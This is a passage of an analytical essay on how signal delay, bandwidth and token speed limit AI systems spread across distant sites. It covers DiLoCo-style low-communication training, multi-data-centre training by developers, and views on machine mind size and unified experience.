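The distance at which the ratio reaches 1 also shrinks as token generation speeds up. If the processing time is the time per token, that distance is 2,000 kilometres at 100 tokens per second, 200 kilometres at 1,000 and 12 kilometres at 17,000. A system that met Sandberg's criterion while spread across western Europe would have to fit within a city to meet it when generating tokens 170 times as fast.

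Speeds for large models may not rise much further without new methods. *LIMINAL* (2025), which models the limits on token generation, estimates that systems with the fast memory of that year's leading GPUs level off at about 750 tokens per second per user for a model with 405 billion parameters. Four times the memory bandwidth would raise the limit to between 1,500 and 2,800, a planetary ratio of 150 to 280. Reaching 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter inputs or ways to produce more of the output in parallel. HC1 exceeds 10,000 tokens per second, but it runs a model about a fiftieth of the size.

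Fast chips can also make the machine larger. Most of their speed comes from keeping the model in on-chip memory, which is small, so a large model has to be spread across many chips. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that first-generation Groq chips, with about 230 megabytes each, need around 576 chips in nine racks to run a 70-billion-parameter model at about 300 tokens per second. A newer Groq chip holds about 500 megabytes, but a very large model would still need more than a thousand of them. The shorter tick and the larger machine both raise the ratio. Cerebras avoids some of this spread by putting 44 gigabytes of memory on each wafer.

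Larger models take longer per token on the same hardware. In Erdil's approximation, the time per token grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model 100 times larger takes about 10 times as long. The formula gives a maximum of 966 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B and 56 for GPT-4, based on an unofficial description of GPT-4's design. The ratios of planetary signal delay to time per token are 97 and 6. If more capable AI systems tend to be larger, their ratios will rise more slowly than the speeds of small models suggest.

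Faster chips reduce the time per action less than the time per token, because they don't speed up the tools an agent uses. Cerebras found that GPT-5.6 Sol finished a sample of professional tasks 5.6 times as fast on the Ultrafast service, although it generated tokens up to 14 times as fast. If generation was 14 times as fast throughout, Amdahl's law implies that it took about 88% of the original time and everything else took 12%. Even instant token generation would then make these tasks only about 9 times as fast. If the processing time is the time per action, the ratio of signal delay to processing time could therefore rise to at most about 9 times its level on the standard service, unless the tools also became faster.

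## How often the distant parts of an AI system must exchange data

A high ratio of signal delay to processing time slows an AI system only if its distant parts often have to wait for each other, and that depends on what the system is doing. When a model runs on many GPUs, those that share a layer exchange data hundreds of times per token. When several copies of a model train together, they normally exchange data once per training step, and researchers have found ways to reduce this to once every few hundred steps.

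### Ordinary training

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. At each step, the system processes a batch of text and calculates a gradient, which gives how much a slight change in each parameter would change the loss. A procedure called an optimizer then uses the gradient to adjust the parameters.

Large training runs usually divide each batch among several copies of the model, a method called data parallelism. Each copy has its own group of chips and calculates a gradient from its share of the text. The copies average their gradients and all make the same adjustment, so they begin the next step with identical parameters. No copy can continue until the average is ready, so one slow or broken chip can hold up the whole run.

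Signal delay is a much smaller problem than the amount of data, and would not by itself make this impractical over long distances. Suppose eight sites sit 5,000 kilometres apart on a fibre loop around the Earth, so a signal takes 25 milliseconds to reach the next site. If the sites add up their gradients by passing them around the loop and then pass the total around again, the data makes 14 hops in 350 milliseconds. If each training step otherwise took 5 seconds, the sites would spend about 6.5% of their time waiting for signals to travel.

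### Bandwidth and delay

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, each stored as one byte, and two sites send each other a complete set over a link that carries 1 terabit (a trillion bits) per second in each direction. Each set is 8 trillion bits, so it takes 8 seconds to send. If the sites are on opposite sides of the Earth, signal delay adds 0.1 seconds, for a total of 8.1. Moving the sites next door would save 0.1 seconds, while doubling the bandwidth would save 4.

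Signal delay matters more for small amounts of data. A signal takes 0.1 seconds to cross the link, and the sender can transmit 12.5 gigabytes in that time, so anything smaller spends longer travelling through the fibre than the sender takes to transmit it.

The table shows how much the 8.1 seconds slow training if each step takes 5 seconds. The last column gives the bandwidth the sites would need if they kept training during each transfer, so that the data only had to arrive before the next exchange.

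| Steps between exchanges | Time spent training between exchanges | Share of time spent waiting | Share due to signal delay | Bandwidth needed to send in the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 seconds | 62% | 0.8% | 1,600 Gbps |
| 24 | 2 minutes | 6% | 0.08% | 67 Gbps |
| 100 | 8 minutes | 1.6% | 0.02% | 16 Gbps |
| 500 | 42 minutes | 0.3% | 0.004% | 3.2 Gbps |

The distance between the sites hardly affects any of these figures. But the savings from exchanging data less often are useful only if copies that train alone for minutes at a time still produce a good model.

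### DiLoCo

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested this with a method called DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted it from federated learning, in which many separate devices train a shared model. It works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters.
2. Each site trains its own copy for H steps on its own share of the text, using an ordinary optimizer and without contacting the others.
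3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference records the combined effect of all H steps.
4. The sites average their differences.
5. A second optimizer treats the average as if it were a gradient and applies it once to the starting parameters. It uses momentum, which means that it carries over part of its earlier adjustments. All the sites then start again from the result.

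In the main experiment, eight copies of a model with 150 million parameters exchanged data every 500 steps. They started from a model already trained for 24,000 steps and trained for another 64,000, so they exchanged data only 128 times. The resulting model had a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same amount of computation. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.) A single copy that made eight times as many updates reached 14.72 but took eight times as long.

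Exchanging data every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 made models trained with DiLoCo only slightly worse, raising perplexity by 2.9%. The final result was also about the same whether the sites trained on similar text or on different kinds. But the largest of these models had only 400 million parameters. Each exchange also sent the whole model at once, and the sites stood idle while they waited for it.

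Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) removed both drawbacks in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*. They divided the model into fragments and exchanged them at different times, which evened out the traffic. The sites also kept training while the data travelled, and they compressed each number they sent to 4 bits. Two copies of a model with a billion parameters, exchanging each fragment every 100 steps, reached the same loss as ordinary training after 250 billion tokens and sent 11 terabytes instead of 4,418. The researchers estimated that training over a link of 1 gigabit per second would take about 9 hours with their method and 1,097 with ordinary training. The new method scored slightly higher on two standard tests and lower on a third, a set of school science questions (41.9% against 44.2%).

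In their experiments with a model of 500 million parameters, an update that arrived ten steps late raised the loss by less than 0.2%. If each step takes 5 seconds, the delay is 50 seconds, or 250 times as long as a signal takes to reach the far side of the Earth and return. The 2.6-second round trip between the Earth and the Moon would be well within this tolerance.

### The cost in quality

The largest set of comparisons comes from Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using one, two, four or eight copies that exchanged data every 30 steps. They adjusted the settings separately for each model and gave every method the same number of tokens.

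The loss rose with the number of copies and fell with the size of the model. With eight copies, it was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training for the smallest model and 1.1% higher for the one with 2.4 billion parameters. With two copies, it was 0.7% higher for the smallest model and 0.1% lower for the 2.4-billion-parameter one. If the trend continued, two copies would do better than ordinary training above a few billion parameters. Charles and colleagues confirmed this on models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, using less than a hundredth of the communication.

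A single copy trained with DiLoCo's second optimizer also did better than ordinary training at every model size, so part of DiLoCo's success comes from a better optimizer. This improvement hides some of the harm from separating the copies. Eight copies had a loss about 4.0% higher than that single copy's for the smallest model and 1.5% higher for the model with 2.4 billion parameters. With ordinary training, the 2.4-billion-parameter model had a loss 5.4% lower than one with 1.3 billion, so separating the copies gave up about a quarter of the gain from nearly doubling the size.

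### Sites that run at their own pace

In all these versions, the sites had to stay synchronized, so one failure could stop them all. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each site runs at its own speed. The model was split into 24 fragments and the sites exchanged a different one at each step, so each fragment was exchanged every 24 steps. A central program averages the fragments from whichever sites have reported and sends the result back while the sites continue training.

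One experiment tested how long that program should wait. Eight copies of a model with 2 billion parameters ran on two generations of Google's chips, with the slowest copies 18% behind the fastest. The researchers then added another 10% variation in speed.

| Rule for the central program | Time spent on useful work | Average on text tests | Average on image tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight copies | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
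| Go ahead once one copy reports | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Go ahead after a short wait, of up to one step | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

The model was considerably worse when the distant parts of the system never waited for each other's work, but a short wait restored nearly all of the quality without leaving any chips idle. The system still worked well when its parts used slightly old information from each other, but it did much worse when each average was missing most of the other parts' work.

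With more careful settings, eight copies roughly matched ordinary training at larger sizes. At 9 billion parameters, they averaged 68.0 on the text tests, against 67.8 for ordinary training, and 55.3 on the image tests, against 56.2. They trailed on the image tests by 0.6 to 2.1 points at all three sizes compared. When the 2-billion-parameter model trained on 50 times as much data, the eight copies led by 1.5 points instead. Random variation between runs could explain some of these small differences.

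*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) also describes training a model with 12 billion parameters on eight groups of chips in four regions of the United States, connected by links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. It reports that the run was more than 20 times faster than ordinary training over the same links. Sending a full set of two-byte parameters at that speed would take between 38 and 96 seconds, which would explain a difference of about that size if each step took 5 seconds. The paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because anyone who planned ordinary training at this scale would reserve much more bandwidth. Signals cross the United States in about 20 milliseconds, so the run mainly tested low bandwidth and provides little evidence about long delays.

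The blog post's comparison of 0.84 gigabits per second with 198 comes from a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model spread over eight data centres. The simulation assumes that each step takes 1 second and that the chips must spend 95% of their time computing. With 5-second steps, both bandwidth figures fall by about a factor of five, to 0.17 and 40 gigabits per second.

| Method | Largest model tested | Copies in main comparison | Steps between exchanges | Saving in communication |
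|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo (2023) | 400 million parameters | 8 | 500 | 500 times less data |
| Streaming DiLoCo (2025) | 4 billion | 2 | 100 | 400 times less data |
| DiLoCo scaling laws (2025) | 10 billion | 1 to 8 | 30 | Over 100 times less data |
| Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 12 billion | 8 | 24 for each fragment | About 240 times less bandwidth, in simulation |

Other researchers have had less success. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* cites a 2025 study by Acker and colleagues, in which a variant of DiLoCo did worse than ordinary training, and later fine-tuning did not close the gap. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes DiLoCo's exchanges as still requiring a lot of bandwidth and easily disrupted by slow or failed sites. The paper's method keeps the chips busier by letting the copies of the model agree only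 approximately, but it has been tested only on models of up to about a billion parameters.

The largest model in the published results here has 12 billion parameters, about a hundredth of the size of a trillion-parameter model. The penalty for separating the parts of the system shrinks as models grow from 35 million to 10 billion parameters. This gives some reason to expect that the penalty would stay small at a trillion parameters, but none of these results confirm it.

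### What developers have disclosed

Developers of large models already train across several sites, at least in part with ordinary averaging. According to *Multicluster training*, a page of technical notes, Google trained copies of its first Gemini model in step both within and between data centres, with each copy running on groups of 4,096 chips. It is unclear how many sites there were or how far apart they were, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

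Microsoft has connected data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory* puts roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometres) apart. Light would take about 5.6 milliseconds to travel that distance through straight fibre, or about 0.1% of a 5-second training step. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space available at any single site, so the company built a dedicated AI network and added over 120,000 miles of fibre across the United States in a year. Meta also runs training jobs across several data centres.

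OpenAI's own methods are less clear. Transformer reports that Dylan Patel, founder of the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, said Microsoft's and OpenAI's actions suggest that they have worked out how to train across multiple data centres. He pointed to Microsoft's contracts with fibre companies, worth more than $10 billion. He is inferring this from spending that would also make sense if the links mostly carried other traffic.

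Despite these links, companies still want very large single sites, which Transformer takes as a sign that splitting a run across sites loses a substantial amount of efficiency. Distance within a site also affects building design. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that its new data centres have two storeys partly to shorten delays by packing the chips closer together. These chips also have to run the layers of each copy of the model, and the layers exchange data far more often than the copies do.

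### How far multi-site training could go

*Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, considers a 10-gigawatt training run powered by spare capacity at 23 gas power plants. A 4,800-kilometre fibre network would connect new data centres near the plants. The analysis concludes that such a run is technically feasible with data parallelism. A signal would need only 24 milliseconds to travel the full length of the network.

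Training over the ordinary internet has lagged much further behind. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* found that the largest models trained this way had used about 1,000 times less computation than leading models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. Its examples include a model with 40 billion parameters from Nous Research. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* cites a more recent project, Covenant-72B, which trained a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet, but the number of parameters alone does not show how much computation a run used. The two estimates differ largely because of who owns the links. A company that lays its own fibre can buy enough bandwidth for ordinary averaging, whereas volunteers on the internet are limited to the connections they already have.

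Data movement also limits training at a single site. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a run of at most three months on present technology becomes inefficient beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ arithmetic operations. Past that point, moving data within and between GPUs takes longer than the calculations. DiLoCo reduces the traffic between copies of the model but not the traffic within each copy, so it could only partly relax this limit.

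### Running one model across distant sites

Running a model involves smaller exchanges of data than training one, but unlike in training, the exchanges cannot be delayed. Suppose engineers divide a model between layers and place the pieces at different sites, and each piece sends 8,000 two-byte numbers per token. Those 128,000 bits take 0.128 milliseconds to send at 1 gigabit per second. The signal takes 100 milliseconds to reach the far side of the Earth, and a thousand times more bandwidth would not shorten that trip.

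The 200-millisecond round trip limits such a model to five tokens per second in each conversation, the same as a model split into two halves. The number of pieces makes no difference if they sit in order along a loop around the Earth. If they were out of order, a token would zigzag between continents and take longer.

A model can read a prompt much faster than it can write an answer. All of the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the model can process them in one pass. A prompt of 100,000 tokens would send 1.6 gigabytes across each gap between sites, which takes 13 milliseconds at 1 terabit per second. The prompt needs only one trip around the loop, whereas an answer of the same length would need 100,000 trips and take more than five and a half hours.

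This is why providers keep a whole copy of a model at one site and place further copies in other regions. A question from the far side of the Earth takes 100 milliseconds to arrive, and the start of the answer takes another 100 to return. The rest of the answer streams back with no further delay from distance. At 100 tokens per second, a 500-token answer takes 5.2 seconds, compared with about 100 seconds from a model spread around the planet. A copy in the user's own region would save the 0.2 seconds of travel time. Providers also use several regions because a single copy can't serve millions of people and a local fault should not cut everyone off.

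The saving grows when an agent uses tools. If an agent runs 50 commands one at a time on a computer on the far side of the Earth, the round trips add 10 seconds. Keeping the agent next to its tools avoids this delay.

### Copies that exchange messages

Many copies of a model at distant sites can also work together by sending each other text. A message of 1,000 tokens takes 10 seconds to write at 100 tokens per second and 0.1 seconds to travel to the far side of the Earth, so the delay adds 1%. At 1,000 tokens per second it adds 10%, and at 10,000 the message takes as long to travel as to write. Distance would therefore matter more for faster models, though they would still lose far less time than a model with its layers spread over the planet.

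Text carries much less information than the internal signals of a model. Charles and colleagues used a vocabulary of 32,768 possible tokens, so each token conveys at most 15 bits. Two halves of the model in the earlier example pass each other 128,000 bits per token, over 8,000 times as much. The copies can share conclusions and instructions, but no copy has access to what another has worked out and not written down.

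The copies share their parameters, so they are more closely connected than people who send each other letters. If the parameters stay fixed while the copies run, their general knowledge and habits cannot drift apart, and only their working notes differ. Cannell's comparison with languages that split up over centuries applies better to copies that keep learning from what they do.

DiLoCo suggests a way to merge what separate copies of an AI learn, but it may not achieve what Bostrom imagined, a billion copies that all know what any one of them learned in the past hour. The bandwidth would be manageable. Each site could average the changes in its own copies and send one merged set to the others every hour. For a trillion one-byte parameters, this would take a little over 2 gigabits per second between two sites, however many copies each ran.

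*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* found that the updates from different copies of a model point in almost perpendicular directions, so the average of M updates is only about 1/√M as long as a single one. For eight copies that is about a third, and for a billion it is about 1/32,000. Averaging the lengths separately from the directions corrects this, and it helped considerably with 16 copies. But it can't restore what is specific to each copy, so a fact learned by only one copy in a billion would be almost absent from the average. The 2023 experiments used up to 64 copies and showed little further gain beyond 8 or 16.

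The copies could share notes instead. If a billion copies each wrote 1,000 tokens an hour, sending all the notes to each site would take only about 4 gigabits per second. But a copy would have to read 280 million tokens per second to keep up with them all. Some copies would have to summarise the notes for the rest, much as Sandberg's higher levels deal with only a small part of what happens below them. Reading speed therefore limits such a group more than the distance between copies does.

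### Results that would count against each view

The view that a fast mind must be small fits what happens when engineers run a model across distant computers. The strongest evidence against it would be a system spread over several continents that solved hard step-by-step reasoning problems as quickly as one with the same chips in a single building. Such a system would most likely use a small local model to guess what a distant large model will write, and the small model would have to keep guessing correctly on hard problems. DiLoCo does not count against the view in the same way, because its copies of a model learn together without having to work together from moment to moment.

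Bostrom's argument that a machine mind can be much larger than a brain is strong if the mind only needs to run at a human pace. Five tokens per second is about 225 words a minute, and people speak at about 150. Engineers could therefore build a planet-wide model that writes faster than people talk and gives the same answers as a compact version. It is less certain that the extra size would be useful, since models too large for any one site might be no better than the largest that fit.

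DiLoCo is the best support so far for the view that distant parts of an AI system rarely need to communicate, but it concerns only learning. Even for learning, a widening gap in quality between DiLoCo and ordinary training at hundreds of billions of parameters would count against the view. To test the view for thinking, researchers could give a group of copies of a model a fixed amount of time and computation and vary how often they may exchange messages. If the group solved fewer problems as the exchanges became rarer, while a single tightly connected model solved them easily with the same total computation, the view would be wrong for those problems. Results would probably vary with the task, since a search through many separate possibilities is much easier to divide than a long proof.

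None of these experiments could be evidence for or against the view that a unified experience requires signals to cross the system within a short window. A model split between layers does the same calculations whether its pieces are a metre apart or spread around the Earth. Apart from tiny rounding errors, it produces the same words, including any about its own experience. Whether a model spread around the Earth met Sendall's condition would depend on the length of the window, but only the timing of its answers would show how far apart its pieces were.

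How well a group of copies performs would not show whether it contains one subject or several. Good performance would show only that the copies share enough information to work together, as separate people in a company can, and poor performance could result from delay, which can slow a single mind too. Testing the window view would require a sign of unified experience in machines. Researchers still lack such a sign, and nothing the system writes could provide one.
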